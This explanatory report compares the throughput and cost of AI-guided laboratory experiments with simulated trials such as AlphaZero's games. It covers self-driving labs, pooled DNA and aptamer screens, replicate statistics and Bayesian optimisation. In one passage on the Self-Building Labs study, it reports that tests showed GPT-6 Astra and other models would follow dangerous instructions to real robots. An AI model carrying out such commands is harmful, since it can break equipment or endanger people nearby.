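Incubation time also varied. When the laboratory was busy, plates sometimes stayed in the incubator for up to 30 hours instead of 20. Others went into a different incubator that shook them, and came out after six hours. So the 20 hours was partly chosen to suit the equipment rather than fixed by the reaction.

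Six rounds of 20-hour incubation add up to five days. If the laboratory could incubate all the plates in a round together, nearly all the rest of the six months went on other work, such as dispensing, buying ingredients, fixing the noise and preparing new extract. The last three rounds took only two months, although they included more than half of the mixtures.

### How the campaign compares with AlphaZero

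The paper gives two totals for the campaign, 29,527 mixtures on 480 plates and 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. Both work out to about 62 mixtures per plate, so they probably count similar plates. The smaller total covers the six rounds, and the larger one seems to include about 100 plates that the team ran outside them. The mixtures in the table add up to 28,008, fewer than either total. The paper also mentions almost 150,000 data points, which fits 36,000 mixtures in four copies.

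Based on the larger total, the laboratory tested about 200 mixtures a day. AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess in nine hours, or about 117 million a day, which is roughly 600,000 times as many trials. The ratio is above 700,000 with the smaller total and about 470,000 at the faster pace of the laboratory's last three rounds.

Most of the gap comes from the length of each trial. An incubation took 20 hours, nearly 20,000 times as long as a game, which took about 3.7 seconds. The rest comes from the number of trials running at once. AlphaZero had 5,000 chips playing games, about 30 times the average of about 165 mixtures in the laboratory's incubators. Multiplied together, these two differences make a gap of roughly 600,000 times.

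Ginkgo could close the smaller part of the gap by adding equipment. It would match the number of games AlphaZero played at once if it kept about 65 full plates incubating at all times and could prepare and measure them quickly enough. Even then, AlphaZero would complete nearly 20,000 times as many trials a day.

The ratio does not mean that AlphaZero learned 600,000 times as much. A chess game has only three possible results, although AlphaZero also learned from the positions in each game. Testing a mixture shows how much protein it produces, a new fact about chemistry that nobody could have calculated from a short list of rules.

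AlphaZero also started with much less knowledge than GPT-5. It began with random moves, and its first 36,000 games took under half a minute and made up less than 0.1% of its training. GPT-5 had learned from a large amount of text before the campaign began, so it could make reasonable guesses from the start. It later read about the previous record, and 36,000 mixtures were enough for it and Ginkgo's staff to beat that record.

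### Measuring while the reaction runs

Chemists can also speed up a search by taking more measurements from each experiment. In a flow reactor, ingredients react as pumps push them through a narrow channel, and sensors near the end measure the product.

After changing the mixture, chemists usually wait until the old liquid has left the channel and the readings have settled. In AIChE's *Speeding Up “Self-Driving” Labs* (2025), Milad Abolhasani of North Carolina State University explains that chemists may wait 20 to 30 minutes for one measurement of a ten-minute reaction.

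Abolhasani's group removed most of that wait with a reactor that changes the mixture continuously and takes a reading every half second, according to NC State's *Researchers Hit ‘Fast Forward’ on Materials Discovery with Self-Driving Labs* (2025). Ten seconds of reaction then provide 20 readings instead of one. Because the conditions are always changing, the group has to work out which steady conditions each reading corresponds to.

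The researchers tested the design on quantum dots, tiny crystals whose colour depends on their size. The system collected at least ten times as much data as earlier flow reactors did in the same time, and used fewer chemicals. After training on these data, it identified the best candidates on its first attempt.

A reading every half second adds up to 7,200 an hour, compared with two or three under the old method. The gain in useful data is probably much smaller, because the mixture barely changes between readings half a second apart. The reaction is also no faster, so a chemist who wants to know what a mixture looks like after ten minutes still has to wait ten minutes.

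The method suits liquids that react within minutes and flow past sensors that can measure them. A powder in a closed furnace is much harder to observe. A-Lab's researchers usually know what went in and what came out, but not what happened in between. According to Scientific American, they are installing a furnace system that will follow reactions as they happen, so they can adjust an experiment before it finishes.

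## What each usable result costs

A company can double the number of chess games its program plays by starting a second copy on another rented chip. The copy costs almost nothing to make and plays as well as the original. The fixed cost of developing the program, F in the formula C = F + cN, stays the same however many copies run.

A second laboratory needs its own rooms, robots, instruments and staff, so k laboratories cost about kF + cN. According to LabCritics' *Ginkgo Bioworks Takes a Step Closer to Experiments-as-a-Service with AI Integration*, setting up a biotechnology laboratory can cost more than tens of millions of dollars before it produces meaningful data. The new laboratory also may not match the old one. Canty, Bennett and colleagues write in *Democratization of autonomous chemical and materials research with self-driving labs* that any self-driving laboratory needs routine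 testing and quality control before other researchers can trust its data.

Equipment that works without people takes a lot of money or time to set up. *Autonomous Chemical Experiments* (Seifrid, Pollice and colleagues, 2022) describes building a self-driving lab in Toronto to look for molecules that could serve as lasers. Ready-made systems were easier to set up but often much more expensive, while home-built ones took far longer. The group used both. They bought their main robot, which can run 48 reactions at once inside a sealed box, but still had to write their own software to control it.

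Some jobs that a chemist finds easy are hard to automate at any price. Robots handle liquids well but struggle to dispense small amounts of powder, because the behaviour of individual grains matters at that scale. Connor Coley, a chemical engineer at MIT, says viscous liquids and unstable intermediate products are also difficult. In *AI & the Discovery of Molecules through Autonomous Laboratories*, Coley (2026) compares AI-written recipes to the children's exercise of telling a robot how to make a peanut butter and jelly sandwich, in which the instructions always leave something out.

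### Setting up a new experiment

Even after a laboratory is built, each new kind of experiment has its own setup cost. Ginkgo Cloud Lab, which runs biology experiments for customers over the internet, charges $799 to develop a way of measuring one new molecule. Development takes two or three weeks, and each sample then costs $44. Including development, the average cost per sample is about $124 for ten samples and about $45 for 1,000.

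In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026), based mainly at the University of Toronto, tried to reduce this kind of cost with AI. They gave an agent using OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a scientific goal, photographs of a laboratory and access to its machines. The agent then had to work out how to run the experiment.

The main test was to make cadmium sulphide quantum dots in a 96-well plate. The experiment varied the acidity and the proportions of two ingredients, giving 48 combinations with two wells for each. A chemist would describe the procedure in a few lines (mix the liquids, seal the plate, keep it warm and measure the light it gives off), but the machines needed much more detail.

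The pipetting robot carried out 236 commands to fill the plate. A robot arm on a rail then went through 19 stages. It carried the plate to a sealing machine, set it down on a holder to regrip it by the short side, and slid it into an instrument that measures light. The plate stayed there for eight hours at 60 °C. The arm had to position the plate to within millimetres and keep it level to avoid spilling the liquids.

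Normally, engineers would program and test all of this. The agent first built a digital twin, a simulation of the laboratory and its equipment, and used it to plan movements that would not hit anything. It also wrote the pipetting program and checked it in a simulator. Small errors in the twin mattered little when the arm was carrying a plate across the room, but fitting the plate into a slot required more precision, so the agent practised those movements on the real robot, using cameras and a force sensor. Thinking through every movement was too slow for a chemical procedure, so the agent saved the successful sequences as ordinary programs that could run without it.

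The twin also let the agent try things that would be impractical with real equipment. To fit a chemistry system into a sealed box, the agent compared 10,000 combinations of equipment position and robot grip, in ten rounds of 1,000. It also modelled the system's 28 channels for liquids and gases in about 90 minutes. After calibration, the predicted times at which liquid would pass a sensor were within 1.4 seconds of the real times, on journeys of five to ten minutes.

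These results show that an agent can do a good deal of the engineering, but the team has not yet measured how much time or money this saves. People still approved the plans and prepared the chemicals by hand. In one case, they had to give the agent the correct needle depth because the cameras could not show it. Some machines also failed without reporting an error, so the agent could not detect the failure. Even if the engineering took no time, the plate would still need eight hours at 60 °C.

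Mistakes during setup can also do more damage in a laboratory. A simulated robot can crash thousands of times without damaging anything, but King warns that one wrong command to real equipment can break it, waste scarce materials or put people in danger. Bai and colleagues limited the arm's speed, made it stop on unexpected contact and gave people a way to halt the whole experiment. They did not rely on the model to refuse dangerous instructions, because tests on real robots had shown that GPT-6 Astra and other models would follow them.

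### The price of one trial

In mid-October 2026, an hour of computing time on an H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia, cost $2.74 in an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The price of a one-year rental rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 by March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*.

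Zakka and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot at 417,000 steps a second. If a trial is 1,000 steps, that is 1.5 million trials an hour, or about 550,000 per dollar at $2.74 an hour. The soft body that Ou and colleagues simulated needed much more computation, but a dollar would still buy around 12,000 trials. Both groups used other chips, so these figures are rough.

| Trial | Price | What the price covers |
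|---|---|---|
| Simulated four-legged robot, 1,000 steps | $0.000002 | Computing |
| Simulated soft body, 1,000 steps | $0.00009 | Computing |
| One reaction in a flow reactor | €4.26 | Chemicals and solvent |
| One of 24 conditions in a protein screen | $8.29 | Full service |
| Testing whether one protein can be made | $39 | Full service |
| Making and purifying one protein | $149 | Full service |
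| One tissue slide and a day of instrument time | $772.50 | Rate for the institute's own researchers |

Ginkgo Cloud Lab charges $39 to test whether an extract of broken-open cells can make a given protein, and returns the answer in five to ten days. The same money would pay for 14 hours on an H100, enough for about 21 million simulated trials with the four-legged robot. Protein trials are cheapest when bought as a set. According to Ginkgo Cloud Lab's *Full API Reference for AI Agents*, a customer can try one protein under 24 conditions for $199, or about $8 per trial.

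Some trials, such as analyzing a tissue slide, tie up an expensive instrument. Seattle Children's *Rates for Genomics and Spatial Biology Services* (2026) lists $386.25 to prepare a slide for a machine that maps RNA or proteins in tissue, and another $386.25 for each day on the machine.

The chemicals can be very cheap. Smith and colleagues, who ran the GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo, made protein in wells that held 20 microlitres, less than a drop of water. At the unit prices in their paper, the ingredients of the winning mixture cost under three cents a well. A commercial laboratory also pays for plates, DNA for each customer's protein, machine time and staff. Smith and colleagues argue that reagents and consumables, rather than staff, make up most of the cost in an autonomous laboratory.

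*La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives detailed costs for a flow reactor, which pumps small amounts of liquid past a lamp and measures the product. An AI agent directed the reactor in search of conditions that gave a high yield of one chemical. Each reaction used only 0.65 millilitres of liquid, but the machine needed another 25 millilitres of solvent to push it through the tubes and clean them afterwards. This solvent cost €3.00, or about 70% of the €4.26 total for each reaction. A million reactions would use 25,000 litres of solvent, which the laboratory would then have to dispose of.

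Running the language model cost €4.38 per reaction, more than the chemistry. With a little electricity, the total came to €8.81 per reaction. A campaign directed by people cost only €4.65 per reaction, but it ran 50 reactions instead of 23, so the agent's campaign was 13% cheaper overall. The agent's campaign also found a lower yield, 58.8% against 70.9%. Neither total includes the time people spent supervising the machine, which nobody measured. At a hypothetical wage of €40 an hour, five hours of a technician's time would have roughly doubled the €203 cost of the agent's campaign.

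Trials on a computer can also cost this much when each one is a large calculation. In *AlphaLab* (2026), AI agents planned and ran about 50 computational experiments in a typical campaign. Each experiment cost $3 to $4 in language model calls. Computing time would add $100 to $600 per campaign at cloud prices, bringing the total to roughly $5 to $16 per experiment. The gap in the table therefore applies to cheap simulations, such as those of robots and games, and much less to research in which every trial involves training a new model.

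Prices for physical trials also apply only when the laboratory knows how to make what it wants to test. Coley notes that some molecules take months or years to synthesise, and price lists do not include these.

### One sample at a time

Laboratories can often make samples in parallel but have to measure them one by one. Bai and colleagues analysed a different reaction using nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which identifies molecules by how they respond to radio waves in a magnetic field. Each measurement combined 64 scans taken 20 seconds apart, so it took about 21 minutes. At that rate, measuring a full plate of 96 samples would take 34 hours.

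Taking only 16 scans would cut the time to a quarter but double the noise, because random noise in an average falls with the square root of the number of readings. A second instrument would double the speed without adding noise, but the lab would have to pay for it.

Canty and colleagues describe another way to save time, which is to replace a slow measurement with a quick one that tends to correlate with it. For example, measuring a spectrum may take seconds, while measuring how long a material lasts in open air can take years. The relationship may not hold for new kinds of material, so the laboratory has to keep checking it with slow measurements.

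### How noise multiplies the number of trials

A chess program gets the exact result of every game. In the Ginkgo campaign, by contrast, four wells with the same mixture gave different amounts of protein, so one well was not enough to tell whether a good result came from the mixture or from chance.

A laboratory can roughly estimate how many replicates it needs to compare two candidates. Suppose it tests each candidate n times. Let s be the standard deviation between replicates and d the real difference between the candidates, both as percentages of the average yield. The difference between the two measured averages then has a random error of s√(2/n).

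The laboratory reports a difference only if it is more than 1.96 times this error, which keeps false alarms to 5% when the candidates are really equal. To detect a real difference 80% of the time, d has to be larger than that threshold by another 0.84 times the error. So d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n), which gives

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² s²/d²

The table compares the 40% noise of some early mixtures in the campaign with the later median of 17%. It illustrates what the replicates could cost at Ginkgo's list price of $8.29 per condition.

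| Noise | Difference to detect | Replicates per candidate | Cost per candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 30% | 6 | $50 |
| 17% | 10% | 46 | $381 |
| 40% | 30% | 28 | $232 |
| 40% | 10% | 251 | $2,081 |

Small improvements take many replicates to detect because the number needed, n, depends on the square of s/d. A difference one-third as large needs nine times as many replicates. Ginkgo's staff reduced the noise from 40% to 17% by changing the ingredients, which cuts the number of replicates by a factor of about 5.5. For comparisons like these, that helps as much as having more than five times as many machines. Canty and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between spending more on accurate equipment at the start and running more experiments later.

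With the campaign's four replicates and 17% noise, a laboratory can reliably detect a difference of about 34%. This is enough to find large improvements, but not to rank mixtures that are almost equally good. The three cheapest mixtures in the final tests cost $422, $425 and $430 per gram of protein. Their yields were within 1% of each other, while the standard deviations between replicates were 6% to 10%, so any of the three could be the best.

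Results for some candidates are also much noisier than the median. Of the six leading mixtures, the one with the highest average yield in 384-well plates made 0.78 grams per litre, with a standard deviation of 0.58 across eight wells. The runner-up made 0.72, with a standard deviation of 0.38. With this much noise, the difference between them is far too small to show which mixture yields more.

Testing many candidates also produces false positives. If a laboratory compared 7,500 mixtures with a standard recipe and none of them was any better or worse, a 5% false alarm rate would still produce about 375 apparent differences, around half of which would look like improvements. Laboratories therefore usually screen candidates with a few replicates and then retest the best ones more carefully. This uses far fewer wells than giving every candidate 46, although it can miss a good candidate that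 happened to do badly in the first test.

Measuring the same sample again is easier than making a new one, but it removes only the noise from the instrument. The plate reader at Ginkgo already averaged 30 flashes of light for each well. Averaging could not correct for a well that had received slightly too much of one ingredient.

Simulations can also be noisy, for example when a robot starts each trial in a random position. The same formula applies, but the replicates are almost free. At the prices above, 251 trials with the four-legged robot would cost about a twentieth of a cent.

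### Failed runs and drifting instruments

Some physical trials use up materials and time without giving a result. If each run costs c, a fraction p of runs succeeds, and each candidate needs n usable replicates, the cost per candidate is about nc/p.

The flow-reactor campaign shows how p can fall. Besides the runs that produced the 23 results in the final record, Müller and colleagues count seven others, but the run numbers in their log suggest at least ten. If each extra run used a full set of chemicals, chemicals and solvent cost between €5.50 and €6.10 per usable result instead of €4.26.

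Several runs failed because the NMR signal was too broad to trust. In one case, the agent ran the same reaction three times, at roughly 40 to 60 minutes each. The first two readings failed the quality check and showed yields of about 27% and 26%. The third passed and showed 45%. If the software had accepted the first reading, it would have rated these conditions as mediocre. But the two rejected readings were nearly identical, so it is hard to be sure that the third was correct.

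Later in the campaign, soon after the best yield of all, three of five accepted results were zero. The technician advised the team to discard all results from that period, including two above 45%, and the campaign resumed with fresh chemicals. The campaign took more than five days, including 34 hours of machine use and a stop of nearly two days to prepare the hardware.

More replicates do not help when an instrument drifts, because they all have the same error. In a separate experiment, Müller and colleagues used a robot that mixes liquids and photographs droplets to measure the angle at which they meet a surface. A backlight moved slightly, and the software could no longer find the edge of some droplets. The program recorded each missing measurement as 180°, the worst possible value. Two of these false results were for mixtures close to the best ones found so far, so the program learned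 to avoid the most promising area.

The agent later noticed that the program was treating missing data as bad data, and fixed the error. It could not have known about the backlight, which a person discovered. A simulator can have bugs too, but once a programmer fixes one, every copy has the fix and can repeat the affected trials within minutes.

Laboratories check for drift by including samples with known answers. On each plate in the Ginkgo campaign, 45 of the 384 wells held protein at 15 known concentrations, with three wells for each. These wells tested no new mixtures, but they were needed to compare plates measured in different months. Laboratories also have to guard against contamination. More than half of the extra solvent in the flow reactor was used to wash out the remains of one reaction before the next.

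### Samples that cannot be reset

Researchers can't restore a physical sample to an earlier step as they could a saved game, and the sample's properties can depend on the order and duration of the steps as well as on the ingredients.

Seifrid and colleagues describe a robot that made thin films for solar cells, varying the amount of one additive and the time each film spent in a furnace, from zero to 240 seconds. A film heated for 240 seconds can't then be tested at 60, so the robot has to make two films to compare those times, and any accidental difference between the films adds noise. With only two things to vary, the search was still manageable, and two separate campaigns each reached the same answer in less than 30 hours.

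Longer procedures take more time and fail more often, so each usable result takes longer to get. The Toronto group's laser molecules are chains of smaller building blocks, and the robot attaches one block at a time in a reaction that takes 16 hours at 65 °C. With 116 building blocks and four rounds of attachment, it could make about a million different molecules, each needing 64 hours of heating. At a hypothetical success rate of 90% per round, only about 66% of attempts would produce the final molecule. A failure in the last round would also waste the three before it.

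Chemists can get part of the advantage of restarting a simulation from a saved state by making a large batch of an intermediate product and dividing it. To try ten different building blocks in the last position of a four-reaction synthesis, they could run the first three reactions once and the last one ten times, for 13 reactions instead of 40. This works if the intermediate is stable enough to store and the larger batch reacts in the same way as a small one. A film already on its glass plate is harder to divide, and a battery that has been through 500 charging cycles can't be returned to an earlier state.

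## Physical experiments that do run in the millions

A single tube of liquid can hold a trillion different molecules, far more than the 44 million games of chess AlphaZero played in training. Biologists and drug companies use this capacity to run pooled screens, in which they test very many labelled variants together in one experiment and then use a machine to read the labels of those that succeeded. A round still takes days or weeks, but it can test every candidate the laboratory has.

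### A trillion compounds in one tube

A DNA-encoded library is a collection of small molecules, each joined to a strand of DNA that records how a chemist made it. The chemist divides a solution among, for example, 1,000 wells. Each well gets a different chemical building block and a short piece of DNA that identifies the block, and both attach to the same molecule. The chemist then mixes the contents of all the wells, divides the mixture among 1,000 wells again, and adds another block and piece of DNA to each. After two cycles, the mixture contains a million compounds (1,000 × 1,000), and the DNA on each one identifies its two blocks.

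With m wells and k cycles, the chemist runs m × k reactions and gets mᵏ compounds. Four cycles with 1,000 wells would give a trillion compounds from 4,000 reactions. In an ordinary automated laboratory, every extra candidate needs an extra reaction.

*Exploring Chemical Spaces in the Billion Range* describes how testing the library takes only a few more steps. Researchers fix a protein, usually one involved in a disease, to tiny beads and add the whole library. They wash the beads several times, which removes most of the compounds and leaves those that hold tightly to the protein. They then recover the remaining compounds, copy their DNA and read it with a sequencing machine.

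The machine counts how often each label appears. If a compound has a share f₀ of the labels before the test and f₁ afterwards, its enrichment is

E = log₂(f₁ / f₀)

A compound whose share of the labels rises from 1 in 1,000 to 8 in 1,000 has an enrichment of 3, because that share has doubled three times.

One scientist can usually screen a DNA-encoded library in days. According to Scientific American's *DNA Tags Help the Hunt for Drugs*, the drug company GSK had a library 500,000 times larger than its conventional collection of 2 million compounds, or a trillion compounds. Even a simulator running 1,000 trials a second would need decades to test that many. *Barcode-free hit discovery from massive libraries* reports that conventional collections, which keep each compound in its own container, typically hold 0.5 to 4 million compounds and may cost billions of dollars.

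Larger pools also seem to produce binders that work at lower concentrations. *Highly Parallel Translation of DNA Sequences into Small Molecules* reports that pools of 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵ biological molecules generally yield binders that work at nanomolar concentrations. Binders from conventional collections of about a million compounds need micromolar concentrations, roughly a thousand times higher. But the two groups contain different kinds of molecule, so size may not explain the whole difference.

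The DNA label limits which reactions chemists can use, because every reaction has to leave the label intact. Chemists can't make some compounds this way, according to Scientific American. *Design and synthesis of a chemically diverse, lead-like DNA-encoded library* describes a library of 3 million compounds that relies on one well-tested type of reaction.

### Molecules that are their own labels

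Aptamers are short strands of DNA or RNA that fold into shapes that can bind a target. They need no separate label, because each strand's sequence identifies it. Enzymes can also copy the strands that bind, so a laboratory can repeat the test on them. In the standard method, called SELEX, researchers start with around 10¹² to 10¹⁴ random sequences and repeat the selection five to 15 times. Each round takes days to weeks, according to *Aptamers targeting immune checkpoints for tumor immunotherapy*.

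Even these pools contain very few of the possible sequences. *Machine learning guided aptamer refinement and discovery* (Bashir, Yang and colleagues, 2021) puts the practical limit at about 10¹⁵ strands, or roughly a billionth of all sequences 40 bases long. That many strands would weigh about 20 micrograms, while one copy of every possible 40-base sequence would weigh around 25 kilograms.

Researchers can also attach a label to a protein. In *Mega-scale experimental analysis of protein folding stability in biology and design*, Tsuboyama, Dauparas and colleagues (2023) joined each small protein to a DNA copy of its gene. They exposed the pool to an enzyme that cuts unfolded proteins faster than folded ones, pulled out the intact proteins and read the attached DNA. They repeated this at different enzyme concentrations to calculate each protein's stability.

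One such experiment tests up to 900,000 variants in a week, or nearly 130,000 a day. AlphaZero ran trials in chess about 900 times faster than this, and roughly 600,000 times faster than the GPT-5 campaign at Ginkgo. The experiment's reagents cost about $2,000, or a fifth of a cent per variant, but DNA synthesis and sequencing cost extra.

Tsuboyama and colleagues kept about 776,000 of their 1.8 million measurements, after removing proteins that were too stable to measure, were completely unfolded, or gave inconsistent results with two cutting enzymes. The remaining results agreed fairly well with published measurements of purified proteins. The method suits only small proteins, and those in the final set were 40 to 72 amino acids long.

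Random DNA is easy to make in huge variety, but Bashir and colleagues report that pools in which someone has specified every sequence reach only about a million sequences. A laboratory that lets an AI system design each candidate therefore works with batches about a billion times smaller than random ones.

Many pooled screens also give coarser scores than the one for protein stability. Bashir and colleagues coated particles with aptamers, sorted them by whether they bound a protein at several concentrations, and trained neural networks to predict the results. Networks trained on the exact sequencing counts did no better overall than networks trained only on which thresholds each aptamer had passed, so the half a billion readings had mostly provided pass-or-fail information.

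This was still enough to guide a search. The team tested 187,499 aptamers, including many that the networks had suggested. When the team changed a few bases in good aptamers, the networks' changes produced 11 times as many of the strongest binders as random changes did.

### Google's agents and the problem of sticky DNA

Google Research announced in October 2026, in *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, that it had connected AI agents to laboratory tests, including pooled screens. In *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery*, Cutts, Coller and colleagues (2026) describe agents that designed aptamers for two human proteins. One, thrombin, which helps blood to clot, has grooves that naturally bind DNA and already had several known aptamers. The other, myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, has no such groove.

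The agents designed about 1,000 candidates for each of three main rounds. Each round took about ten days, including the time to make and deliver the DNA, and cost $1 to $3 per candidate. People did the laboratory work and gave the agents the raw sequencing counts. From the second round on, the agents analysed the counts themselves and used them to design the next pool.

| New designs that bound their target | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
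|---|---|---|---|
| Thrombin | 0 of 167 (0%) | 54 of 208 (26%) | 131 of 311 (42%) |
| Myoglobin | 20 of 196 (10%) | 9 of 244 (4%) | 184 of 549 (34%) |

The first thrombin designs failed because the fixed sequences at the ends of each strand, which the copying step requires, stuck to the part that was supposed to bind the protein. For the next round, the agents modelled the whole strand and added base pairs to hold the binding part in shape.

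Many of the myoglobin designs were G-quadruplexes, compact folds that form in guanine-rich DNA. These folds can stick to many surfaces, including the beads, so the team also tested the pool on bare beads and on other proteins. In one comparison from round 2, 72 of the 89 sequences that bound myoglobin were designs for other proteins.

An agent identified from the counts that the G-quadruplexes were the cause. In round 3, the agents moved 72% of the myoglobin designs to other shapes, and those designs produced 180 of the 184 hits. Without the extra tests, the search could easily have moved towards G-quadruplexes instead. When the team trained a simple classifier on early results without subtracting the bead background, the classifier learned to favour guanine-rich sequences and ranked later pools the wrong way round.

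A laboratory can learn more about failed strands from a designed pool than from a random one. If it starts with 10¹⁴ random strands and takes 500 million readings, it can read at most one strand in 200,000, so it learns a lot about the strands that pass the test but almost nothing about those that fail. Cutts and colleagues could count nearly all of their designs before and after the test, and the agents learned from the failures too.

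The team then made eight of the thrombin aptamers individually. The four strongest, all based on known aptamers, bound at an estimated 25 to 133 nanomolar. Of the four that the agents had designed from scratch, two bound weakly and two showed almost no binding. The individual results closely followed the order of the pooled scores, so the pooled screen separated strong binders from weak ones well.

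It is less clear how much the agents' reasoning contributed. Google did not compare the agents with ones that received no feedback, or with a simpler program that chose the designs. It also switched to a different set of agents after the first round. However well they reasoned, the agents had few chances to learn, because they waited about ten days for each set of results.

Proteins usually take longer to test, because a laboratory has to make a gene for each one and get cells to produce the protein. Cutts and colleagues estimate that each round takes three to six weeks. Kim, Myaskovsky and colleagues pooled this work in yeast (*Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design*, 2026). Each yeast cell carried the gene for a design and displayed the protein on its surface, so the gene served as the protein's label.

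The target was FAP, a large enzyme linked to disease. In four design campaigns, software generated about 103,000 proteins, and the team put 5,000 of them into the pool, along with slightly mutated versions. A machine sorted the cells three times, with less of the target each time, and sequencing found 327 of the original designs in the cells that remained. The campaign directed by a researcher alone supplied 50 of them, and the one directed by an agent alone supplied 105. The two campaigns that a researcher and an agent ran together, each with a different way of scoring designs, supplied 67 and 105. The team measured only four proteins individually, and these bound the target at 3.0 to 9.1 nanomolar.

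Google is also working on automating laboratory experiments. *Semantic Representation for Agentic Self-Play in Automated Laboratories* (Delley, Coller and colleagues, 2026) presents a digital twin that checks an agent's instructions before a pipetting robot carries them out. The twin stopped one agent from lowering eight pipette tips, 72.0 millimetres across, into a trough 71.2 millimetres long. But it tracks volumes and positions, not how liquids mix. In a test with dye and water, each step should have halved the concentration but reduced it by a factor of only 1.4 to 1.8. A person found the cause by watching a video, which showed dye collecting at the bottom of the wells. So far the team has reported tests only with dye and water.

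### One trial per droplet

A pooled screen must keep each result with its own label. This is difficult with enzymes, because an enzyme's product drifts away and mixes with the products of other enzymes. In droplet microfluidics, a chip keeps the trials separate by enclosing each enzyme, its gene and a test chemical in a droplet of water surrounded by oil. If the enzyme works, the droplet typically glows, and the chip diverts it for sequencing.

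*Ultrahigh-throughput screening in drop-based microfluidics for directed evolution* (Agresti, 2010) reported a screen of about 100 million enzyme reactions in ten hours, using less than 150 microlitres of reagents, or about three drops of water. That is around 2,800 reactions a second, twice the rate at which AlphaZero played games of chess. The screen was 1,000 times faster and a million times cheaper than the best robotic systems of the time. It would have tested some variants more than once, so it covered fewer different enzymes than reactions.

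Robots that fill plates run around 10,000 assays a week, according to *Ultrahigh-Throughput Enzyme Engineering and Discovery in In Vitro Compartments*. Experiments in droplets can complete 10 million assays in an afternoon. At the robots' rate, the same number would take about 19 years and more than 26,000 plates.

*Efficient molecular evolution to generate enantioselective enzymes* describes a droplet system that can screen up to 10 million variants a day. The researchers wanted an enzyme that favours one of two mirror-image forms of a drug. They screened 5 million mutants over five rounds and found one 700 times more selective than the original. At full speed, the system could have sorted all 5 million in half a day, but a laboratory also has to create mutants, produce the enzymes and recover the selected variants before each new round.

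### Many compositions on one film

Materials scientists can make many compositions at once by depositing a gradient film. They aim two or three sources of different elements at a wafer from different sides. Each spot receives more of the element whose source is nearest, so the composition changes smoothly across the surface. A spot's position identifies its composition, so it needs no chemical label.

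The wafer takes about as long to make as a single sample, but an instrument usually has to measure it one spot at a time. At a minute per spot, measuring 300 spots takes five hours. This is much faster than making 300 separate samples, but the scale is still far smaller than that of a pooled screen.

Composition can also vary in only two directions across a flat surface, so one wafer can cover all the mixtures of three elements but not of four. Three elements can combine in 231 ways in steps of 5%, including the pure elements and the pairs. Five elements can combine in 10,626 ways, which would take dozens of wafers or more. The whole wafer normally goes through the same heating and cooling, so researchers can use it to test many compositions under only one heat treatment.

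### Why furnaces, batteries and alloys don't fit

A pooled screen works when the variants are tiny, can share a vessel, carry a label that survives the test, and separate by the property researchers want. *Confocal Absorbance‐Activated Droplet Sorting (cAADS) for Enzyme Engineering* stresses the label, because researchers can't screen a pool of mutants unless each gene stays linked to its enzyme.

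| What researchers want to find | Tiny? | Can share a vessel? | Does a label survive? | Does the property separate the winners? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An aptamer that binds a protein | Yes | Yes | Yes, its own sequence | Yes, by washing |
| An enzyme with a glowing product | Yes | Yes, in droplets | Yes, its gene | Yes, with a sorter |
| A better mixture for a reaction | Yes | Only in separate droplets | Sometimes | Sometimes |
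| A furnace recipe for a powder | Sometimes | No | DNA does not | Rarely |
| A battery that lasts longer | No | No | Yes, a printed number | No |
| A stronger alloy | No | No | Yes, a stamped number | No |

Millions of furnace recipes can't be tested together, mainly because every powder in a furnace gets the same temperature and heating time. Powders mixed together would also react with each other, and the grains that conducted ions best would not separate from the rest. The heat would destroy a DNA label long before the furnace reached the temperatures that Fei and colleagues used.

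Each battery needs its own electrical connections and record of charging and discharging. A laboratory can test 1,000 batteries at once if it buys 1,000 test channels, but the cost rises with every battery. An alloy's strength depends on how its crystals and defects are arranged through a piece of metal, so an engineer has to make a piece large enough to pull or press. An engineer can quickly measure hardness by pressing a small point into a gradient film, but a thin film may behave differently from a thick bar.

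Some chemical reactions can be tested together and others can't, as two of the campaigns above show. Both Tsuboyama and colleagues and the GPT-5 team at Ginkgo used cell-free protein synthesis. Tsuboyama and colleagues made different proteins in the same liquid, so they could test up to 900,000 variants together in a week. The GPT-5 team tested different liquid mixtures for making one protein. Combining two mixtures would only have made a third, so each needed its own wells, and the laboratory tested 36,000 in six months.

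## Choosing experiments instead of trying them all

A laboratory that can't pool its candidates can still save trials by using earlier results to decide what to test next. If a little more salt improves a mixture, adding slightly more is a better next test than trying a random mixture. Bayesian optimisation turns this judgement into a calculation. *Benchmarking self-driving labs* (Adesiji, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews studies that measured how much self-driving labs gain by choosing their experiments, and finds that almost all of the studies used this method.

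### Bayesian optimisation step by step

In *Self-Driving Laboratory Optimizes the Lower Critical Solution Temperature of Thermoresponsive Polymers*, Xu, Zhang and Luo (2025) worked with a polymer that dissolves in cool water and collapses into clumps at about 32 °C. Dissolved salt lowers that temperature, and the team wanted a mixture of sodium chloride and sodium bromide that would bring it down to 26 °C.

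The laboratory first measured 13 mixtures spread over the possible concentrations. The software then fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model based on the assumption that similar mixtures give similar results. For each untested mixture, the model gives a prediction μ and an uncertainty σ, which is larger for mixtures further from those already measured.

The software next scores the untested candidates. A common score is the expected improvement, which is the average amount by which a candidate should beat the best result so far. A disappointing result counts as zero rather than as a loss, because the laboratory still has its previous best. If that best result is f and higher is better, the score is

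EI = (μ − f) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), where z = (μ − f) / σ

Here φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area under the curve to the left of z.

In an invented example, the best yield so far is 50%. The model predicts 52% for candidate A, with an uncertainty of 1 point, and 48% for candidate B, with an uncertainty of 10 points. The expected improvement is 2.0 points for A and 3.1 points for B, so the software chooses B. B's predicted yield is lower, but it has a fair chance of being much better than anything tested so far.

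The laboratory runs the candidate with the highest score, adds the result to its data, refits the model and repeats the cycle. Xu and colleagues adapted the score to favour mixtures with a predicted temperature close to 26 °C. The first three mixtures the software chose gave 24.6, 25.8 and 26.1 °C, so the team reached its target after 16 mixtures, each measured three times.

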